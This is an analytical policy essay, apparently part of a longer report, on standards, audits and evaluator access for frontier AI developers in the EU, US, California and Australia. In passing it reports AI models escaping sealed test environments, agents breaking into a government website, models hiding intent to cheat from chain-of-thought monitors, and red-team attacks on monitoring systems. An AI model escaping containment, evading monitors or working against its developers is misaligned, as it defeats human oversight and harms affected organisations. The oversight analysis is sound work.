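Frontier AI fits his description of an opaque field well. Suppose a standard limited how often a model may reveal an intention to cheat in its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. The rule would be concrete and easy to check. But the simplest way for a developer to comply would be to train the model not to write such things down, which might leave it just as willing to cheat but harder to catch. The developer could therefore comply fully and make its model more dangerous. For this reason, METR praised OpenAI for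 not training against the chain of thought.

Wijen suggests three ways to soften the trade-off. Standard-setters can study a rule's side effects before adopting it, for instance with simulations. They can select and train members who share the standard's goals. They can also keep a few core rules for everyone and add versions for particular circumstances. An AI standards body might, for example, write separate rules for models that anyone can download, which would partly answer Mistral's complaint about the Future of Life Institute's index.

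His argument is conceptual, and he doesn't test whether stricter standards achieve less. It also applies only to opaque fields, so it is consistent with the success of strict audits in Gujarat. A later paper, *Issue opacity and sustainability standard effectiveness*, also argues that rigid standards work for transparent issues. It distinguishes opacity caused by complex, changing settings from opacity caused by people's difficulty in interpreting an issue and acting on it. The distinction matters for AI because better monitoring of companies would not by itself reveal which training methods produce a safe model.

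### The case for waiting

On this analysis, it might be better to wait until researchers understand more before writing a standard. A bad label reassures people who ought to be worried, and companies may spend money following rules that later prove useless.

Early standards can also be hard to replace. In *Governing AI through ethical standards*, Auld, Casovan and colleagues (2022) draw lessons for AI from earlier private schemes, mainly on sustainability. They describe how companies and civil society groups use private rules to fend off government, to push it towards particular rules, or to lead by example. They thought that AI ethics standards mostly served the second of these purposes, and that the first standards to appear might gain a lasting advantage.

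But the same paper gives a reason to doubt that any early standard will settle the matter. It identifies three sources of instability: changing demands on governance, events that suddenly focus attention, and local differences. The Hugging Face attack is an obvious example of the second. Auld and colleagues expected private AI rules to keep multiplying, so if a body waits, others may write the rules first, possibly to keep governments from regulating.

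Europe has had to wait for some of its AI standards. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the main dates for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and law enforcement:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
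| May 2023 | The European Commission asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards |
| April 2025 | They miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| May 2026 | Lawmakers postpone the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards are late |
| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard appears |
| December 2027 | Most rules for high-risk systems are due to apply |
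| August 2028 | The rules for AI built into regulated products are due to apply |

When the Commission proposed the postponement, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said it wasn't backing down and wanted the standards to be ready before the rules applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The article also mentions lobbying by large technology firms and concerns from Washington, so the missing standards may not have been the only reason for the delay.

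The main objection to waiting is that it has no obvious end, because developers keep changing the systems that researchers are trying to understand. Waiting for standards also delayed legal duties that didn't depend on settled science. In Digi.no's Norwegian opinion piece *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a member of the European committee writing the standards says they will make it clearer how to comply but not easier, and advises companies to keep preparing rather than wait. The author is a paid adviser to companies and so may have an interest in saying this, but is probably right that a firm can document its risks without a finished standard.

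The European delay is only weak evidence that unsettled science was the obstacle. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that European standards take six years on average, while the Commission had first allowed about two for AI. The first AI standard took less than three and a half years, which was faster than the European average. In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average to four years, still a long time in AI, and allowing companies to use interim texts and back-up specifications in the meantime.

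Waiting for a committee also doesn't remove the value judgements from a standard, and outsiders may find it hard to see who makes them. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Process standards first

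A body that doesn't want to wait for the science to settle can begin with rules about how companies work. Both EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, do this. EN 18286:2026 covers quality management for high-risk systems, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Experts can agree that a company should name someone responsible for risk, keep test records and investigate incidents, even if they disagree about what makes a model dangerous.

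*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) argues that voluntary private standards, written in an open process with many stakeholders, are the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI when ideal governance is out of reach. The paper draws on the success of standards in earlier digital technologies. That success suggests private bodies can write good technical rules, but it is weaker evidence that companies will comply with safety rules, because they have more to gain from breaking a safety rule than from ignoring a common data format.

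Process standards also have the most disappointing record of any kind of standard at reducing harm. Compulsory certification under Responsible Care had no detectable effect on pollution or accidents. An AI developer could likewise follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model, and the public may not realize that the certificate covers only how the company is managed.

This objection is weaker if the process rules produce evidence that outsiders can use. For example, a standard could require a developer to report its test results under every reasonable way of scoring cheating, and to let an outside evaluator read the records. This would stop the developer from quietly choosing the scoring method that gave the lowest figure, though it wouldn't show that the model was safe.

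Even a good process standard will become outdated. ISO usually revises its standards every five years, although a committee can start sooner. On that schedule, a standard published in October 2026 would come up for revision in 2031. It would make sense to put the lasting duties in the main standard and leave the details of each test to a separate document that a smaller group of experts can update every few months.

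### Provisional rules and safety cases

A more ambitious approach is to write rules about results now, but treat them as temporary. This is the idea behind experimentalist governance, which Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed largely from studying the European Union. It works in a cycle:

1. The participants agree on a broad goal and a provisional way to measure progress.
2. Each company or local authority chooses its own method of reaching the goal.
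3. They all report their results, and others compare and question them.
4. The participants revise the goal, the measure and the rules in light of what they have learned.

This partly answers Wijen's worry about uniform rules, because companies can use different methods and abandon a measure that turns out to be misleading.

A safety case can supply the evidence for step 3. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. The operator must make the argument, and a regulator examines it. For an AI model, a developer might claim that the model can't help a beginner make a biological weapon. The developer could support this claim by showing that the model lacks the knowledge, that its safeguards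 withstand attack, or that monitoring would catch the user in time. A reviewer would look for the weakest part of the argument.

A safety case can combine several imperfect tests, so it doesn't depend on any one number. METR reasoned similarly about GPT-5.6 Sol. Although its main measurement had failed, it concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement seems reasonable, but OpenAI had supplied the other scores and had the right to review METR's report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

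A company that writes its own safety case will look for reasons to believe that its product is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. For AI, a reviewer may also lack the knowledge to spot a bad argument.

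Companies may also revise provisional rules whenever the rules become inconvenient. Several developers have already weakened their pledges to pause. Learning from failure is also a poor method if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe. A standards body can reduce both problems by fixing the revision date in advance, giving outsiders a vote on any relaxation, and keeping the stricter rule in force until there is evidence to justify changing it. It also needs reports of near misses.

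### Pachocki's proposal for a common limit

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a provisional rule. Developers would agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, the proposals also include shared norms for evaluating models and for having critics attack safety cases.

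Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give a probability to every token that might come next. If *p₁* to *pₙ* are the probabilities that a model gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then:

*perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)*

Suppose the probabilities for three tokens were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4, which means the model was as uncertain on average as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 1 would score 1.

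Pachocki argues for using perplexity on the grounds that surprising new abilities mainly come from better prediction. If so, a limit on perplexity would restrain general capability without anyone knowing in advance which ability will be dangerous. Developers can also calculate perplexity without building a separate test for every danger.

Mint's *Explained* lists four problems with perplexity that he acknowledged. Developers use different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without improving their perplexity. And nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity, because some text is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

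The third problem seems the most serious for a limit, because a company could keep its perplexity above the agreed figure and still make its model much more capable by improving its reasoning. The limit would therefore depend heavily on the unspecified "other measurements". The first and last problems also make each other worse, because small differences in perplexity will matter most at the frontier, where developers would need to compare their figures very precisely.

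The proposal leaves most of the threshold question open. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) notes that Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. According to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026), it is also unclear what safety milestone would lift the limit, how anyone would measure it, and who would verify it. As one example of a milestone, Pachocki gave a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. But someone would still have to show that the new monitor worked on models that may be trying to evade it, so the problem of validity would return.

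A limit could also delay useful defences. In September, Pachocki wrote that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. He also thinks AI could help bring fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, which would leave little time to perfect a measure before agreeing on a limit.

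Developers could begin by testing the measure. An independent evaluator could run each company's models on the same new, unpublished texts and score how well they predict the text per character, since the companies divide text into tokens differently. It could then check whether the models with the best scores also had the most worrying abilities.

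## Which audits and certificates exist for AI developers?

AI developers can get certificates, but these cover how a company manages AI or how a finished product performs, and don't show that a frontier model is safe. Outside researchers examine the models more closely. Since October 2026, a team from METR has worked inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as an employee, while OpenAI has signed narrower agreements with four organisations. The developers still choose who examines them, and an unfavourable report about a model has no automatic consequence. California now regulates who may audit AI, and Australia plans to make independent evaluation compulsory.

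### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is probably the best-known standard for which frontier developers hold certificates. It is a process standard that requires an organisation to adopt a policy on AI, make people responsible for it, assess the risks and the effects on the public, and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and record-keeping, and the organisation must justify leaving any out.

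Certification bodies issue the certificates, not ISO. The company chooses and pays the certification body, and a separate accreditation body supervises the certifier. Auditors read the company's documents, interview staff and check a sample of records. A certificate lasts three years, with a lighter audit every year. If a company doesn't correct a serious failing, the certifier can refuse, suspend or withdraw the certificate. The public normally sees the certificate and its scope but not the audit report.

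Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for some of their cloud and AI services. A certificate for a cloud service may not cover the team that trains the company's next model.

Suppose a developer's rules require staff to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and a senior manager to approve the release. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check that staff ran the test and recorded the result, and that the manager signed. The auditor would not repeat the test or decide whether the result was low enough for release. If the test was poor or the manager too tolerant of risk, the company could release a dangerous model and keep its certificate.

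Anthropic's certificate was presumably still valid in 2026, when Claude models got out of test environments that were supposed to be sealed and into the systems of outside organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, describes the episode. The auditors had not certified Claude's behaviour, so the episode doesn't necessarily mean they made a mistake.

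### Certificates for products and agents

Some newer schemes examine a product instead of the company behind it. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which also certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, announced three such schemes in October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One tests finished applications such as chatbots for correct answers, factual consistency and toxic language. It covers the customer's data, prompts and safeguards as well as the underlying model. Another assesses how a company manages the risks of one product, and leads to a certificate and a BSI mark.

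The third scheme prepares makers of high-risk biometric systems for the checks that the EU's AI Act will require. BSI is running the scheme as a pilot because it does not yet have the official designation to issue the regulatory certificate.

These services can help a bank check whether its chatbot answers customers correctly, but they were not designed to test whether the underlying model could help someone attack the bank.

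AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance against the harm agents cause. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and effects on society. The company selling the agent pays for an outside audit of its policies and for technical tests that try to make the agent misbehave. It has to repeat the tests every few months to keep the certificate, which makes sense because agents change often.

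AIUC-1 is linked to insurance, so unlike with most certificates, an insurer that has to pay claims loses money if the tests are too lenient. Nuclear utilities face similar pressure from their mutual insurer. Insurance policies cap payouts, however, so an insurer has a strong interest in preventing an agent from giving away refunds, but much less interest in whether a disaster costs ten or a thousand times the cap.

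### The Appia Foundation

One frontier model may be used in hundreds of products, and each buyer could ask for its own evidence that the model is sound. The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June, aims to reduce this duplication. It will publish open specifications that turn general standards, such as ISO's, into criteria that an assessor can check. The specifications will have two layers, one of requirements and guidance and the other of material for carrying out assessments.

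Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* gives the example of a recruitment tool. One company builds the language model, a second adapts it to assess candidates, a third connects it to the employer's systems, and the employer's staff configure it. If a rejected candidate asks how the tool made its decision, it isn't clear which of them should answer. Under Appia's specifications, each company would show that it had met the requirements for its part and pass the evidence down the chain.

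This would save work, but if the evidence about the underlying model is wrong, every company that relies on it will be wrong too. Evidence about a component may also be incomplete, since a model that is safe in a chatbot may behave differently when it can send emails and spend money.

Appia's 13 founding members were all businesses, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Anthropic or Meta. Some of them assess AI products for a living, and one, Armilla AI, insures such products. The members support the foundation and write the specifications in working groups open to all members. Clubic points out that they will have to follow the rules they write. A planned advisory council will include academics, governments and civil society. As with Responsible Care, an advisory panel isn't enough to make Appia a multi-stakeholder initiative in the stricter sense.

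OpenAI hopes Appia will provide a "missing trust layer" (*Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*), in which third parties check whether companies conform to standards. For now, Appia does not check companies itself and has no penalties. According to the Linux Foundation, Appia's steering committee has not yet decided whether to develop or own certification schemes. Appia is therefore at level 2, though its specifications are meant for levels 3 and 4.

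### Standards for the audits themselves

An annual audit can be out of date within weeks if a developer retrains its model. The European standards body ETSI has published a specification, TS 104 008, for continuous audits. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) explains how they work:

1. The company collects the requirements that apply to its system, from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies.
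2. It turns them into measurements with thresholds, for qualities such as accuracy, privacy and security.
3. Software gathers evidence from logs, test results and data, and compares it with the thresholds. It does this at set intervals and also when something changes, such as the model itself.
4. If the company corrects a problem, the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

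The company can review the results itself or give an outside auditor access to them. Software can check results against a threshold every hour, which suits products that change often, but the method depends on choosing the right threshold. Nobody has settled what the thresholds should be for the most serious risks of frontier models.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) focuses on audits of frontier developers. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, launched it in January 2026. AVERI has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is, so a company could do badly in a very thorough audit.

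This distinction is useful because people now use "audit" for anything from a two-week test to a permanent team. But AVERI's levels are a proposal, and no developer has to use them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that, without uniform rules, evaluators have to deal with companies much more powerful than they are and with possible conflicts of interest.

### METR's reviews

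METR, a non-profit, had examined frontier developers for several years before anyone proposed placing evaluators inside these companies. At first it mainly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI has given outside researchers early versions of its models since GPT-4, and METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5. More recently, METR has also reviewed companies' arguments that their models are safe.

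In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version, then a revised one. METR published reviews of both and explained how they differed, so readers could see that the text had changed during the process, which they usually can't with a commercial audit.

In May, METR also publicly criticized Anthropic's case about the risks of AI that automates AI research, concluding that the case did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about how people used the model. Its sample was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. This criticism is good evidence of METR's independence, but no rule required Anthropic to act on it, such as by delaying a model or withdrawing the report.

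METR has also tested companies' defences. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and in October a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI. METR says both exercises found new vulnerabilities. *Frontier Risk Report* describes an earlier pilot, in February and March, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought.

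Strictly, none of this is a third-party audit as defined earlier, because METR has no agreed standard to check companies against. It judges for itself whether an argument is convincing. That may be the best anyone can do at the moment, but it makes the results hard to compare between companies, and much depends on how good METR's judgement is.

Money is less of a problem for METR than for most evaluators. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it has still relied on developers for some resources. OpenAI gave METR free access to its models for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR used about $400,000 worth, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR used in the investigation came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

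### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Amodei's pledge of 12 September to embed evaluators was more ambitious. Anthropic first chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and pays for its work directly. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide reports that Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. This differs from the $1 billion fee from Anthropic to Accenture that The American Conservative described.

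The arrangement with METR is better. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* sets out the terms:

- **Access.** They have company equipment and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.
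- **Exclusions.** They can't see customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears leaks, because the evaluators may also work for other developers.
- **Publication.** METR can publish its views on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic has no veto. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR considers them excessive, it can say so publicly.
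- **Separation.** METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

These terms seem to have been hard to get. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. So a new evaluator would have much less freedom than METR, at least at first.

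Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement, although it would have to explain this publicly.

The team may also be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. They probably can't check everything, but six people who can choose what to look at and ask the staff where the problems are may still find more than a larger team that sees only what the company selects.

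### OpenAI's four agreements

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. The terms appear in thezvi's critical review, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo can establish it independently |
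| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader second assessment depends on further agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers |

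According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to omit a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any omissions affect its conclusions.

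In one of these investigations, six Apollo researchers will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that models have not attempted it during internal use. An outsider with access only to the finished product could hardly check either claim.

The agreements still fall short of what Altman promised. The four assessors have no access to Slack, the messaging system staff use to discuss their work, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which was a central purpose of Amodei's proposal. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also view the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. They may have a grievance, because OpenAI had recently fired them, allegedly for sharing information improperly with outside partners, but the published terms support their view.

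A report by the Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes assessors who test a developer's safety claims with their own methods from those who add to what the developer can do internally. Goodfire mostly does the latter, so its work is not really an audit. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public learns less from it about whether to trust the company.

Anthropic has therefore carried out much of its pledge, and OpenAI has carried out less. As of mid-November, OpenAI had not announced when Apollo's four months would begin.

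### The White House accord

The White House accord asks for less than embedded evaluators but covers more companies. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to stop them from hacking into other systems.
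2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no organisation with voting members, and each company chooses and presumably pays its own auditor. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the agreement imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge, and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

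The third layer concerns a company's controls, not its models, so it has the same limit as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Each company also designs its own controls, so two companies with clean reports might have very different ones. This may improve, because the signatories promised to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

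On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, CNA (2026) reported:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

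The dates make the accord much easier to check, because anyone can ask in January which auditor a company has hired. The order is a little odd, because companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards those auditors will apply are due. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic already has evaluators from METR and Accenture, so both should meet the first deadline fairly easily.

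A separate federal scheme covers the models themselves. In August the White House showed developers a draft framework for vetting frontier models before release. The framework is also voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026). Without the text, outsiders can't tell what standards a model must meet.

### California's laws on auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI audits on 9 September 2026. They regulate the people who carry out the audits, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes. Neither law requires developers to be audited.

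AB 1405 creates a register, and from 1 January 2029 only those on it may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The definition would probably exclude a test of a model's capabilities that has no connection to a legal duty.

Registered auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not audit a company if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. No one who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months may work on it. A consulting firm with a large joint business with its client might have difficulty meeting the condition on objectivity.

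SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above the register. The state will designate "independent verification organisations" that have suitable expertise, use credible methods and are independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify safety standards. The original deadline for designating the organisations was 1 January 2028, but on 18 September Newsom ordered officials to bring some deadlines in the two laws forward by about a year. In the same order, he raised the possibility of placing these organisations inside frontier developers.

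The bill had changed a great deal by then. Plural Policy's *SB 813* (2025) records that its title was "Multistakeholder regulatory organizations" when Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025. According to LegiPlex's brief summary, *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025), these organizations would have certified AI systems, and a certificate could have protected developers in lawsuits. A January 2026 draft would have set up a state commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The final law gives the work to an existing agency.

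Some of the legal incentive remains, since an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm under one of the new laws, according to Mondaq. That could be valuable to a developer. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But this protection also gives developers a reason to look for a lenient auditor, and the laws appear to let them choose their auditor, as the old system in Gujarat did.

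OpenAI supported both laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. The complaint is reasonable for small auditors and software companies that work in many states, though auditors can base their procedures on ISO's and NIST's standards.

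### Australia's proposal

After OpenAI's agents got into a government health website, Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate requirements for all frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the companies would have to keep their systems secure, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to updated rules.

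| | California's AB 1405 | California's SB 813 | Australia's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Law | Announced, with no draft legislation |
| Must a developer accept an outside check? | No | No | Yes |
| What the outsiders examine | Controls needed to comply with state law | AI systems and models | Frontier models |
| Who may do it | Any registered auditor | Organisations that the state has designated | Undecided |
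| When it applies | From January 2029 | From January 2027, with designation of the organisations later | No date yet |

A new regulator would enforce the Australian rules with "significant penalties", and the country's AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. If parliament passes the rules, the regulator could use an evaluator's unfavorable findings as the basis for a fine, a consequence that METR's criticism of Anthropic did not have.

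A parliamentary committee recommended "limited use protections" to encourage companies to report problems early. These would restrict how the authorities could use a company's voluntary disclosures in enforcement action against it. American aviation treats near misses in a similar way. The November announcement didn't mention these protections, but the government has accepted a separate recommendation to explore them.

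The government has not yet defined a frontier AI company or set the size of the penalties. It must also decide what independent evaluation will involve, including how to balance real scrutiny against companies' wish to protect their models and commercial secrets. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements show why these details matter. Both companies say they have given evaluators access, but only the METR team at Anthropic can investigate whether the company keeps its promises.

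## Would a standards authority founded by the developers be stronger?

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found, could replace each developer's private promises with common rules. It would probably be much weaker than its model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Brokers can't do business without belonging to FINRA, and a government agency can overrule it. Developers would join the planned authority voluntarily, no agency would supervise it, and the companies haven't said what would happen to a member that broke its rules.

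### Is it running yet?

In early December 2026 the authority still appears to be only a plan. The original report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (24 September), cited people familiar with the matter, who said the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, repeated the story four days later but could not verify it, and described even the name as tentative. OpenAI has confirmed less, saying on 15 September that it was working with other developers on a standards body, according to The Straits Times. At least one news aggregator says the authority has launched, but no founding announcement, chief executive or rulebook is publicly known.

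### How the government dropped out

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that writes rules for its members and disciplines them, with or without a government supervisor. In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed one for frontier AI, supervised by a federal agency. The best-known version came on 14 July from Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Hassabis was then chief executive of Google DeepMind. His standards body would develop in stages:

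1. It picks benchmarks that identify a "frontier" model, and updates its tests perhaps every quarter.
2. Developers voluntarily hand over their models for review, up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests for dangerous skills, such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.
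5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown.

Developers would help write the first tests. Later the authority would write its own and keep them secret, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them.

Hassabis expects "Frontier Lab" status to carry prestige, which would give companies a reason to take part. But a company would earn that status by building a capable enough model, whether or not the model was safe. Prestige for passing the safety tests would be a better incentive.

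The heads of the other two companies wanted governments to do more. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could immediately block a model's release. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and countries. None of the three had a private body without a government supervisor as his first choice.

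The White House briefly seemed interested. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a proposal, modeled on FINRA, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new regulator would have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which also supervises FINRA.

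That plan stalled because, Stan reports, a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The fullest account, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations may be true. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find consensus within the industry before the government got involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

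The three companies had discussed a standards body before Amodei's September essay on pacing the frontier, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Some company representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later. Hassabis is less directly involved in Google's decisions than he was in July. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), he stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, now chairs Google DeepMind, and plans to spend more time on policy.

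### What the authority would do

The reported functions belong mostly to levels 2 and 3:

| Reported function | Level of engagement |
|---|---|
| Set benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation | 2, code of conduct |
| Write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents | 2, code of conduct |
| Define how developers' earlier voluntary pledges should work in practice | 2, code of conduct |
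| Support outside organisations that test models before release | 3, auditing, if they test against an agreed rule |
| Set qualifications for independent auditors | 3, auditing |

Defining the earlier pledges may be the most useful of these. For example, a shared risk threshold could replace the ones companies set for themselves under the Seoul commitments. But all three founders have weakened or dropped pledges to pause, so they could easily agree on a definition that suits the least cautious of them.

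A rule requiring developers to share information about incidents could improve on the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, under which sharing is voluntary. The rule would be most useful if it also covered near misses, such as the warning signs OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face attack.

Qualifying auditors would certify the auditors, not the developers or their models. It also wouldn't guarantee honest audits. Gujarat's auditors were well qualified, but the plants they audited chose and paid them. None of the reports about the planned authority covers who would assign auditors to developers.

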